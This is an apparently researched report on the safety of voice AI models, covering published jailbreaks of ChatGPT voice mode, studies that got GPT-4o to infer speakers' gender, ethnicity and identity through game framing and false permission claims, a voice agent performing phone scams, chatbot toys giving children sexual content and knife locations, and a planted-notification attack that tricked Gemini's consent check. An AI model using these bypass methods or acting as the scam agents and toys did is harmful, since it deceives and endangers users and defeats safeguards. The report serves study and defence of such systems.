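Smith said he had just proposed a game in which he played chords and ChatGPT called out songs that would fit them. At first, ChatGPT only shouted the words along with him, but after some back and forth it began to sing. Games and gradual approaches are also common in jailbreaks used to get dangerous information. As in those cases, Smith never needed to argue against the rule.

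The music filter evidently didn't stop the duet either. It may have been designed to detect instruments or finished recordings rather than an unaccompanied voice, but OpenAI hasn't explained what happened.

On 27 September 2024, a user known as Pliny the Liberator posted a recording of ChatGPT rapping "WAP", an explicit song by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion. Pliny wrote that the rap required ChatGPT to change its apparent race, impersonate a public figure, swear and repeat copyrighted lyrics. Futurism called the result a crude imitation of a Black accent and couldn't establish exactly how Pliny had produced it.

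The post named the preset voice as Maple and the style as Nicki Minaj's, so the recording is poor evidence that ChatGPT can clone a celebrity's voice. ChatGPT may have kept the Maple voice and changed only its accent and manner, in which case there was nothing for the classifier to detect. Or the voice may have drifted far enough from Maple that the classifier should have stopped it. It isn't possible to tell which happened from the video without the classifier's scores.

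Accents didn't require a jailbreak. In October 2024, Willison's *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent* described asking ChatGPT to play a Californian pelican speaking Spanish with a thick Russian accent, which it did. He noted that it might refuse to sing unless somebody jailbroke it. Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, a test from soon after the release, also found that ChatGPT would do accents but not impressions of public figures and celebrities.

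These cases are consistent with a prediction Willison made before the release, quoted by Tangermann, that the check on ChatGPT's output would stop users from tricking it into using an unapproved voice. The singing and the accents got round softer rules that depended more on the model's own behaviour. But people rarely post their failures, so a handful of videos can't show how often any of this works.

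### Do other models imitate voices on request?

Some open models can imitate a person, and their developers may consider this a useful feature. In *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant should be able to mimic a particular voice, for example to comfort an elderly person with a familiar one. They collected three short recordings for each of 100 roles and tested whether models could answer spoken questions in character and in the right voice. Speaker-matching software then compared each answer with the original recording.

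| Model | Speaker similarity (0–100) | Speech naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 59.7 | 64.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 51.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 51.6 | 82.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 51.5 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.2 | 54.0 |

The bottom five models scored within a point of one another, which suggests that they answered in their usual voices regardless of the recordings. The two Step-Audio models clearly shifted their voices towards the target speaker's, though the scores don't show whether the imitations would fool anyone who knew the speaker.

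GPT-4o-Audio's result is harder to interpret. It had the highest overall role-play score of the 22 models, 13.7 out of 100, but that score is the product of content quality, speech naturalness, the match between speech and text, and voice similarity. A model could reach 13.7 by playing the character well in its usual voice, and the paper gives no separate similarity score for GPT-4o-Audio.

This is a test of ability, so it doesn't measure how often a model that should refuse to imitate somebody can be persuaded to do so. The jailbreak studies described earlier don't measure this either, because they judged the content of the answers rather than the voice. An assistant that refused to help with a bomb would have passed even if it spoke in a copy of the user's voice.

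The evidence on GPT-Live comes from OpenAI, whose red teamers tried to make the model produce impersonations with the system-level safeguards, including the classifier, switched off. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", and that it prioritized other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. If that is right, the model itself has become harder to manipulate into using another voice since the "No!" recording. OpenAI published no figures or examples for these tests, so outsiders can't check how hard the red teamers tried.

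### Why a fraudster would use a cloning tool instead

Someone who wants a fake recording of a particular person has little reason to trick ChatGPT into making it, because voice-cloning software can make it directly. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a research model that can imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. The user supplies the sample and the words, and the software doesn't refuse. Even if tricked, ChatGPT would have to keep up the imitation while a classifier checked for it.

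The best-documented harms also come from cloning tools, so stopping every jailbreak of ChatGPT's voice would do little to prevent them. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes phone scams in which criminals impersonate a trusted person to get large payments authorised, and the use of artists' voices without their permission.

A fraudster could use a voice assistant to hold a conversation, which a cloned recording can't do. But a criminal could also do this by connecting a text model to a cloning tool in an ordinary cascade. The safeguards in ChatGPT matter more for preventing its users from suddenly hearing their own voices talk back, and for keeping OpenAI's service from becoming a convenient cloning tool.

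### Custom voices and consent

OpenAI still limits ChatGPT itself to a list of voices, though the list has grown. The *ChatGPT Voice* help page lists nine standard voices and 15 more for GPT-Live, most of them for particular languages. At the July 2026 launch, OpenAI described GPT-Live as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation". On 31 July it added SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, to supported GPT-Live audio. The watermark can help to trace a recording afterwards, but it won't warn somebody listening on the phone.

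The launch announcement, the system card and the help page don't mention singing, so it is unclear whether the 2024 ban still applies in any form.

Outside developers have more freedom. When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to them in September 2026, it told any who wanted a custom voice to contact its sales team. OpenAI's developer guide now describes two ways to get one, with very different conditions.

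| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a written description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Eligible customers only | All API customers |
| Consent recording | Required | Not required |
| What the developer supplies | A sample of up to 60 seconds | A description of qualities such as accent, age and pitch |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |

To copy a real voice, the developer must upload a recording of its owner reading a fixed sentence that gives OpenAI permission to create a synthetic version. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from it. The system also rejects a voice sample that comes from a different speaker. Microsoft's similar product, personal voice, copies a user's own voice from a short sample, and Microsoft also limits access based on the customer and the intended use.

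OpenAI's fixed consent sentence stops a developer from simply uploading a clip from an actor's interview, because the actor won't have read the sentence in it. It is unclear whether it would also stop someone who faked the consent with another company's cloning tool. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a test for synthetic recordings, so the review of customers may be the more important barrier.

A check on the output can also confirm less when a business uses a custom voice. In ChatGPT, any voice that isn't on the approved list is wrong. With a custom voice, a classifier could confirm that the model is using the voice the business registered, but not that the person whose voice it is agreed to its use. Confirming consent depends on the checks OpenAI makes when the business creates the voice.

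A voice made from a description needs no consent because it isn't supposed to belong to anyone. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character. Developers must also tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. A ban on names is easy to enforce, but a developer could still describe a famous actor's accent, age, pitch and rasp without naming him. Outside researchers could test how close the result would come, since every API customer can create a voice from a description.

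## Can a speech model be made to say who is speaking or what they are like?

Yes, but the model's answers are often wrong. In tests published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused every plain question about a speaker's gender or ethnicity, but answered many of them when its instructions presented them as sorting tasks. It also named public figures from short clips of their voices. Several other models rarely refuse such questions. Models are good at recognising gender, but much less reliable on age, accent and health.

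### What a voice carries

Some of what a listener notices in a voice comes from the speaker's body. The vocal folds set the pitch, and the throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies more than others. A simple model treats the throat and mouth as a tube of length $L$, closed at one end, with a lowest resonance of

$$F = \frac{c}{4L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. A 17.5 cm tube, about right for a man, resonates at roughly 500 vibrations per second. A 12 cm tube, closer to a child's, resonates at about 730. This difference gives a clue to age and sex whatever the person says.

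A speaker's upbringing shapes their accent, mood changes their pitch and pace, and illness can add a cough or hoarseness. Together, these features can form a voiceprint distinctive enough to identify one person. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes work that combined background sounds with clues in the speech to infer where a user was.

A model can also guess at things a voice doesn't contain, such as income, because ways of speaking correlate with class and schooling. Such guesses easily become stereotypes.

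A basic transcript leaves out nearly all of this, but a speech-native model may use it without being asked. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) had 43 synthetic voices say the same sentence about being a great construction worker, then asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. For a makeup salesperson, it recommended promotion for 9 male voices and 6 female ones.

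With so few voices, the gender gaps could be due to chance. When the researchers asked whether a student sounded confident, the model gave the same answer for all 43 voices. But the voice clearly affected the promotion decisions. The model always output its most likely next word, so random word choice can't explain why those answers differed.

### The lines OpenAI drew

For GPT-4o, OpenAI separated questions about a speaker's identity from questions about their traits. The model should refuse to identify someone by voice, but it may rely on what is said. For example, it should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites it, but refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence. It may also name a speaker who is explicitly identified in the recording.

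OpenAI divided traits by whether audio could plausibly reveal them. It classed inferences about race, occupation, religion, personality, politics, intelligence, appearance and criminal history, among other traits, as ungrounded, and the model should refuse to make them. It classed accent and nationality as sensitive traits that a listener might be able to hear. For these, the model should hedge, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they have a British accent.

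The division isn't always clear. Accent is audible, but it only allows a guess at nationality, since people can keep their accents when they move. OpenAI's examples also don't show how to classify age or emotion.

The table shows how often an early version of GPT-4o and the released version behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Type of request | Correct behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
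| Identify a person by voice | Refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Permitted identification, such as a famous quotation | Answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Ungrounded inferences and sensitive traits, combined | Refuse or hedge, depending on the trait | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Both identification scores rose, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse more. It still failed on 17% of the identifications it should have made.

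The last row is harder to use because OpenAI didn't split it by type of failure. The remaining 16% of failures might be guesses about people's intelligence, which could do harm, or needless refusals to describe an accent, which would mostly be annoying.

OpenAI published less about these risks for its newer model, GPT-Live. The July 2026 system card lists speaker identification and sensitive-trait identification among the subjects red teamers tested, but gives no score for either. The closest scores are for "personal data". On difficult synthetic requests in that category, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.90 for safe behaviour and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97. On difficult requests from real users, both scored 0.96. The card doesn't define the category, which may mostly cover requests for things like home addresses. So outsiders can't tell whether GPT-Live is better or worse than GPT-4o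 at refusing to identify a voice.

### Naming and matching speakers

He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could identify 12 public figures by voice, including politicians, researchers and a poet. They cut 150 clips of 5 to 15 seconds for each person from videos released after the model's training data ended, then removed every clip that GPT-4o could identify from a transcript. In their instructions to the model, they claimed that the speakers had given permission. They tried five versions of the instructions and took the most common answer.

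The table shows half of the results. Accuracy counts only the clips on which the model didn't refuse.

| Speaker | Clips | Refused (%) | Accuracy when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 31 | 16.1 | 100.0 |
| Kamala Harris | 131 | 6.9 | 72.1 |
| Barack Obama | 92 | 2.2 | 64.4 |
| Billie Eilish | 105 | 10.5 | 42.6 |
| Fei-Fei Li | 130 | 3.1 | 35.7 |
| Ocean Vuong | 139 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

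Across all 12 people, the published rates imply that the model refused to name the speaker in about 5% of clips and named them correctly in about 45%. OpenAI's own test had found a 98% refusal rate. The claim of permission may explain much of the difference, but its effect is uncertain because He and colleagues don't report how the model responded when asked to name these speakers without that claim.

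Some of the accuracy may also come from the words, since a transcript that isn't enough to identify somebody can still narrow the possibilities, and the voice may then provide the rest of the information needed. But the model must have used the sound for many of these clips, because it had failed when given only their transcripts.

Private individuals face a different risk, because GPT-4o presumably learned famous voices from recordings that appeared alongside names, and most people have few such recordings. A model could still match an unknown caller's voice to a second recording, which is useful for surveillance even if the model can't name the caller.

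GPT-4o was inconsistent about matching voices. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), Lin, Yang and colleagues gave it two tasks that both asked whether two clips had the same speaker. It tended to refuse one task and answer the other. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions made the difference, though the recordings also differed. On *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian speech, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly, so its low overall score was due to refusals.

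### Guessing age, income and health

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the widest test of speaker traits. They collected 22,064 recordings of real people, many from public lectures, and checked most of the trait labels against biographies or earlier datasets. They then asked 13 models about eight traits, telling each model to act as a forensic voice profiler and ignore the words.

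In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of questions refused, and the second is the share answered correctly. Refusals count as wrong.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini Audio (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Qwen3-Omni-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.4 / 4.3 | 1.2 / 93.9 | 0.2 / 96.4 |
| Accent | 54.4 / 6.5 | 0.6 / 54.1 | 0.1 / 28.4 |
| Age | 25.9 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 38.6 | 1.1 / 20.8 |
| Weight | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 39.1 | 0.0 / 40.3 |
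| Income | 94.2 / 0.1 | 46.3 / 34.6 | 0.4 / 61.2 |
| Education | 65.0 / 20.7 | 29.2 / 9.2 | 0.3 / 58.3 |
| Health | 20.2 / 34.7 | 1.2 / 45.0 | 1.7 / 48.3 |

To see how good a model's guesses are, one has to leave out the refusals:

$$\text{accuracy when answering} = \frac{\text{share correct}}{1-\text{share refused}}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34.6% of the income questions right overall, but about 64% of the ones it answered, so refusals made it look less capable than it was.

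By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini Audio was right about gender on only 12% of the questions it didn't refuse, while guessing would get about half right. Most of those replies were probably evasions that the automatic judge didn't count as refusals, so the model seems to have avoided answering more often than its refusal rate suggests.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash may have inferred income and education from the speakers' words rather than their voices, which would make its scores less alarming than they look. A lecturer's vocabulary and subject can reveal a lot about their education, and a model told to ignore the words still receives them. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on transcripts alone, where they scored below random guessing. A score that low suggests that the models often declined to answer, rather than that the words held no clues, so the test can't show whether the original scores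 came from the words or the voice.

The health scores are even weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because the recordings were coughs, laughs and other sounds without speech. Most models scored between 43% and 50%, which is no better than guessing if the choice was between healthy and ill, as the published examples suggest. Lin and colleagues also tested whether models could judge from a cough if somebody had COVID-19. GPT-4o refused, and every model that tried did worse than random guessing. On a test of voice disorders, the best model other than GPT-4o scored 21.5%, compared with 24.5% for guessing.

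Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning step by step raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accents by 22.1 percentage points. They call this a 4.5-fold improvement, which implies a starting score of about 6%, but their main results give 28.4%, so the size of the gain is doubtful. Reasoning made some other models less accurate.

Refusal rates also vary widely in other tests. *AudioTrust* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio rarely refused questions about age and ethnicity, while Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused almost all questions about age and gender.

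### Games and forced choices

An indirect request makes the inference about the speaker look like a step in some other task. A user might invent a guessing game, ask the model to sort speakers into teams, or allow only two answers, neither of which is "I can't tell". The model may then answer without producing a sentence that resembles the inferences it learned to refuse.

He et al. tested whether GPT-4o would identify a speaker's gender. It refused all three plain versions of the question for all 43 synthetic voices, including one that asked for its best guess even if it was unsure. When the instructions gave it a reason to sort the speakers and allowed only two answers, it got the gender right 93.2% of the time in one scenario and 90.7% in another. The experiment added the reason and the two-answer limit together, so it's unclear which weakened the refusal.

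The test for ethnicity used recordings from seven groups of speakers who had stated their own ethnicity. The model again refused every plain question. When the prompt included a scenario and a list of seven permitted answers, the refusal rate fell to between 23% and 57%, depending on the group. Among the answers given, accuracy was 91.3% for Black speakers, 61.5% for white speakers, 7.1% for Asian speakers and zero for three other groups. Overall, about 32% of the answers were right, compared with 14% for random guessing. This supports OpenAI's decision to class race as an ungrounded inference. Getting past the refusal mostly produced confident mistakes, which somebody could still act on.

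A model can also reveal a speaker's trait without naming it. He and colleagues told GPT-4o to offer men a higher salary than women and to reply with only a number. The number matched the speaker's gender for 42 of 43 voices. A filter that searched for words like "male" and "female" would have missed these replies.

Speech models sometimes describe a speaker without being asked to. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), most models described the speaker's gender and accent when asked only whether two clips came from the same speaker. The prompt had mentioned such cues, so the descriptions weren't entirely spontaneous.

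These experiments put the framing in written instructions, which a developer controls and a caller usually can't change. They are good evidence that a business could use GPT-4o to profile its customers, but they don't test whether a ChatGPT user could get the same result by proposing a game aloud.

### Emotion at work

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions such as medical uses. A study by He and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-4o to refuse to infer emotions in those settings, then pressed it to classify actors' voices as happy or angry for a lawyer's case. GPT-4o refused for only 43.1% of the 174 clips. When it answered, it correctly classified 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones. In a second workplace scenario, it refused for 86.8% of the clips.

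The model refused every time when given transcripts of the same sentences, so the instruction was clear enough in text. But the model didn't follow it reliably when given speech.

The results on the happy clips make the model look more accurate than it is. With two possible answers, 48.3% is no better than guessing, and the model seems to have favoured the answer "happy". An employer who used it to find angry staff would miss about half of them.

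### When an inference would help

A model that never comments on voices would be less useful to some people. A blind person in a meeting may want to know who is talking, and a deaf person reading captions needs the speakers labelled. A language tutor has to assess pronunciation. An assistant that detects panic could check whether the caller is safe, and one that recognises a child's voice could give a more careful answer. Refusals already limit what models can be used for. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused even to count the speakers in a recording.

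He and colleagues reply that a system should receive only the information its job requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. An assistant that takes restaurant bookings needs only the words, so a cascade will do. A language tutor needs the sounds, but not the caller's identity. Training models to refuse improper requests might be simpler, and He and colleagues accept that better training might work, but they point out that their instructions easily got round GPT-4o's training.

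Their alternative is easiest to apply when a transcript is enough. Removing a voiceprint while keeping a tremor or a mispronounced vowel is much harder, because the same acoustic features can carry both. He and colleagues call this an open research problem.

Developers can also limit which people a model will discuss. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025), targeted training raised the refusal rate for questions about bystanders from 45% to 92% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 48% to 96% on Step-Audio-2-mini. After training, Step-Audio-2-mini still refused only 1% of questions about the main speaker.

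An assistant can often respond to signs that a caller is distressed or young without saying that it noticed them. It can ask a caller with a shaky voice whether they are all right, or suggest that a caller who sounds young fetch an adult. A wrong guess then does little harm, which matters because the guesses are not very accurate. In *VoxSafeBench*, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested assigned 76% of voices to the correct age group out of three, compared with 95% for people. That accuracy may be enough to justify a gentler answer, but not to lock an adult out of an account.

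## What have people got deployed voice modes to do?

Outside controlled tests, people have got voice products to rap explicit lyrics, swear as Darth Vader, talk about sex through a teddy bear and move money out of a real bank account. Spoken persuasion played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. The bank experiment used a written jailbreak, the teddy bear often needed only a plain question, and xAI offered explicit speech as a feature of its assistant, Grok.

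### ChatGPT in 2024

The best-known public jailbreaks of Advanced Voice Mode, a turn-based speech-native model, are the Beatles duet and the "WAP" recording. Both date from soon after its wide release in September 2024. Futurism reported that Pliny's post also listed moaning and sound effects among ChatGPT's outputs. A transcript filter could catch explicit lyrics but would probably miss a moan. The evidence for each jailbreak is a video, with no count of failed attempts, and Futurism's article includes no comment from OpenAI.

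In December 2024, the security company SplxAI tried the CISPA researchers' prompts on the audio preview of GPT-4o, a speech-native model for developers. The prompts didn't work when the company played them in a synthetic voice alone. When it mixed in sounds such as car horns and airport noise, the model outlined a bank robbery on the first attempt (*OpenAI’s Voice Model Preview*, 2024).

SplxAI concluded that adding background noise was effective. But it doesn't report how many times it had played the recordings without noise, so the success may have come from trying again rather than from the noise. In a much larger test, Cheng and colleagues found that background noise barely affected GPT-4o-Audio. SplxAI also sells protection against attacks like this one. Its failure with the plain recordings may be the more reliable result, since it agrees with the *AHELM* retest, in which OpenAI's models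 refused nearly all of the CISPA prompts.

### Phone scams through OpenAI's developer service

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang of the University of Illinois tested whether a voice agent could carry out the practical steps of a phone scam. They connected GPT-4o's speech-native real-time voice service to a web browser. In the bank scam, the agent introduced itself as a bank employee and asked for the victim's username, password and security code, then logged in and transferred money.

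The researchers themselves played a victim who believed everything. They counted a run as a success only if it worked on the real website, so the bank scam had to actually transfer money.

| Scam | Successes out of 5 | Browser actions | Call time (seconds) | Cost per successful call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
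| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Fake tax official, paid in gift cards | 1 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

Nine of the 25 runs succeeded, or 36%. With only five runs per scam, one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% (a 95% confidence interval), so the table can't show that bank transfers are harder than Gmail logins. The difference is still plausible, because the bank's website was complicated. Even in the successful transfer, the agent had to retry several steps, including entering the amount. For many of the other scams, most failures came from mishearing something, such as a password.

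The costs cover only successful calls. If failed calls cost about the same, a thief would pay about $12.55 for each successful bank transfer, which is still cheap. TechRadar's *Experts warn some ChatGPT models can be hacked to launch deepfake scams* gives a range of $0.75 to $2.51 per success, but four of the five scams cost less than 30 cents.

GPT-4o sometimes refuses to handle people's login details, so Fang and colleagues put a standard jailbreak template in the agent's written instructions rather than speaking it. They don't report how the agent behaved without the template, so it is unclear how much the refusals would have hindered it.

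The experiment also left out the hardest part of a scam, getting a stranger to believe it. A real person might hang up when a supposed bank employee asks for a password. The 36% is therefore how often the agent could complete the scam once the victim had agreed to everything.

OpenAI welcomed the research and said its newer o1 model was much better at resisting attempts to generate unsafe content. TechRadar took that statement from another news site, BleepingComputer. But the researchers had used GPT-4o, and having a safer model available wouldn't stop GPT-4o from making the calls.

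Demonstrating a scam in a laboratory also gives little evidence of how many criminals use one. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. That estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in it, but it is about actual use, which Fang and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure.

### Grok's explicit voices were a product choice

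In February 2025, xAI gave its Grok 3 model a voice mode with a choice of personalities. According to the technology site The Decoder, these included a storyteller, an "Unlicensed Therapist" and an adults-only "Sexy" mode that imitates a phone sex operator. It is unclear which of the three voice designs Grok used.

The most widely shared recording came from the AI researcher Riley Goodside, who chose Grok's "Unhinged" personality and kept interrupting it with requests to yell louder. Grok screamed for about 30 seconds, insulted him and ended the call. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* treats this as the intended behaviour.

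xAI had written rules that asked Grok to behave this way, so the recording was not evidence of a jailbreak, though the same recording from ChatGPT would have been. Grok's website later exposed some of its persona instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes one that explicitly told the model to convince users of conspiracy theories. Counting offensive recordings would therefore be a poor way to compare how well Grok and ChatGPT resist jailbreaks.

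A product that allows explicit speech still has to keep children away from it. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, found in January that teenagers could easily reach Grok's adult companions and its "Conspiracy" mode. Grok also produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas with its Kids Mode on. Opening an adult mode isn't a jailbreak, even when a teenager does it, but harmful answers in Kids Mode mean the product's own restrictions failed.

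### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its game Fortnite, with a likeness of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon posted clips of the character swearing. The OECD's *Fortnite AI Incident* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also records the character using slurs.

Vader's replies came from a cascaded pipeline, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the text and a model from the voice company ElevenLabs converted it to speech. Epic could therefore have checked each written reply before anyone heard it, but the swearing got through anyway.

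Epic said that it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the problem appearing in the game, and that it "shouldn't happen again", according to an update to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Epic's statement includes no details of the fix and no test results, so it is unclear from the statement whether the fix blocked a few words or made the character harder to manipulate in general.

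### Talking toys

Toys provide the most worrying cases, because the people meant to use them are children. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested three for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The toys were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot; and a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, which is called Grok but has nothing to do with xAI. (A fourth toy couldn't stay connected to the internet.)

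Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, but owners could switch it to other models, including the text model Mistral Large, which suggests a cascaded pipeline. Miko 3 also seems to have transcribed speech, since its screen displayed what it had heard. It sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it started to explain a dance move in the game, even though the user's age was set to five and nobody had tried to trick it.

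The researchers asked plain questions about dangerous objects. Curio's rocket refused most of them, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 said where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, often while advising the child to ask an adult. With Mistral Large selected, it also explained how to light a match. None of this required a jailbreak. GPT-4o's answers may not have broken its rules, because telling an adult where people keep knives is harmless, but FoloToy had put a model that wasn't meant for young children inside a teddy bear.

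Sexual content took longer to elicit. When the researchers raised mature topics early on, all three toys tended to avoid them or send the user to an adult. The researchers then held conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. In one, they started with the cartoon character Peppa Pig, moved on to dating and then mentioned a sexual practice. Kumma explained it, gave more detail when asked, and introduced sexual ideas that the researchers hadn't raised.

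This resembles the gradual escalation that worked on text models in *MUSE*. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Miko 3 had some accidental protection because, in its normal mode, it didn't seem to retain anything from one question to the next, which would keep an attacker from building up to a request.

Murray and colleagues note that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times, and say their published examples are only a sample. The adults who ran the test steered the conversation towards sex, which a five-year-old probably wouldn't do. The answers about matches are more relevant to small children, who could easily ask where to find them.

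### What the toy companies did next

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent a week reviewing their safety and put them back on sale. Futurism reported that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. FoloToy had changed its toy bear after the review, according to The National (2025).

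PIRG then tested the bear again. It no longer gave the instructions for lighting a match or the sexual answers, Harding (2025) reported that December in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is good evidence that FoloToy had fixed the published examples, but weaker evidence that the bear was safe in general, because a company can block known questions without fixing the underlying problem.

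Other toys still had the problem. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the outputs from three AI toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, to be inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm. That figure is a share of the answers in its test, and the rate during ordinary play could be different.

PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma a year earlier, the filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

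Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). That prevents some new sales, but only an update from the manufacturer or its language model supplier could change the toys that families already own.

### When the person speaking is the victim

A flaw in Google's Gemini voice assistant allowed an attack in which the victim, rather than the attacker, spoke to the assistant.

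*Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, explains a planted-instruction attack rather than a spoken jailbreak. SafeBreach also demonstrated the attack on video. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary phone message containing hidden instructions. When the victim asked Gemini to read out recent notifications, the model processed those instructions along with the rest of the text.

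Google had already blocked an earlier version of the attack, in which the planted text told Gemini to act the next time the user said something like "thanks". That version failed every time SafeBreach tried it. SafeBreach inferred from further tests that Google's system checked whether the user had agreed to the action by comparing their reply with the assistant's last message.

The researchers got round this by putting two things in the assistant's message: an innocent question and a request for permission that the victim either didn't hear or didn't understand. When the victim said "yes" to the question, the system accepted it as permission for the hidden request. In the demonstrations, this opened a smart window, started a Zoom video call and saved false information to Gemini's long-term memory.

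Voice made the attack easier. Gemini opened the microphone after asking a question, which invited an immediate reply, and a driver wouldn't be looking at the screen. The assistant also read text aloud, so what it said could differ from what was written. Training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help much, because opening a window isn't harmful, so the system has to establish who asked for it.

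SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same dates. SafeBreach published its report on 3 June 2026. The videos show that the attack worked, but SafeBreach published no overall success rate.

### How much can one recording prove?

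A genuine recording proves that a product failed at least once, but it doesn't show how often the product fails. If a trick works once in 100,000 tries and a million people each try it once, about ten will succeed. Any of them can post a convincing video, which could look identical to a video of a trick that works half the time.

Viewers also have to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary mistakes. The day after OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, its full-duplex model, in July 2026, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* featured a video of the model wrongly answering a simple request from a TikTok user known as Husk. The video shows a mistake, so it provides no evidence about whether the model refuses harmful requests.

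Press tests and small experiments are better evidence than viral clips when they report every attempt. Fang and colleagues did, and their 25 runs are enough for a rough estimate. PIRG's toy tests covered several products and compared short conversations with long ones, but PIRG gave no counts, so the tests can't show whether Kumma gave a bad answer nearly every time or only occasionally.

Most published cases are never retested. Kumma and the CISPA prompts were, and in both cases the original failures had largely gone. An old recording is therefore poor evidence about a current product, though two retests are too few to show that developers fix everything, and both involved failures that had attracted a lot of attention. Companies can also replace the model behind a voice without changing the product's name, so a citation of a "ChatGPT Voice" jailbreak needs to include the date and the model.

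## What protects a live voice conversation, and what does it cost?

A live voice conversation relies mainly on the model's own refusals, because a separate safety check may react only after the user has heard part of a harmful answer. OpenAI also runs such checks on GPT-Live, and they can redirect a reply, cut it off or end the call. Defences of this kind need not add much delay. The bigger drawback is that the assistant wrongly refuses some harmless requests. In a test on open models, the more effective of two defences made them refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

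### Checking speech while it plays

A chat service can hold back a written answer until a filter has checked it, and a cascaded pipeline can do nearly the same. With a speech-native model, the user normally hears the sound a moment after the model generates it. So a streaming check (a safety classifier that runs during the conversation) has to catch a harmful answer partway through.

Let $r$ be the assistant's speaking rate in words per second, $d$ the time between the model producing harmful words and the system stopping the sound, and $b$ the time for which the system holds audio back before playing it. If $d$ is longer than $b$,

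$$\text{harmful words heard} \approx r\,(d-b)$$

At 150 words per minute, $r$ is 2.5. Suppose the check needs two seconds to collect enough speech, classify it and cut the sound. With no hold-back, the user hears about five harmful words. Holding all audio back for two seconds would prevent that, but every reply would start two seconds late. A full-duplex model could hardly work this way, because an "mhmm" that comes two seconds late is useless.

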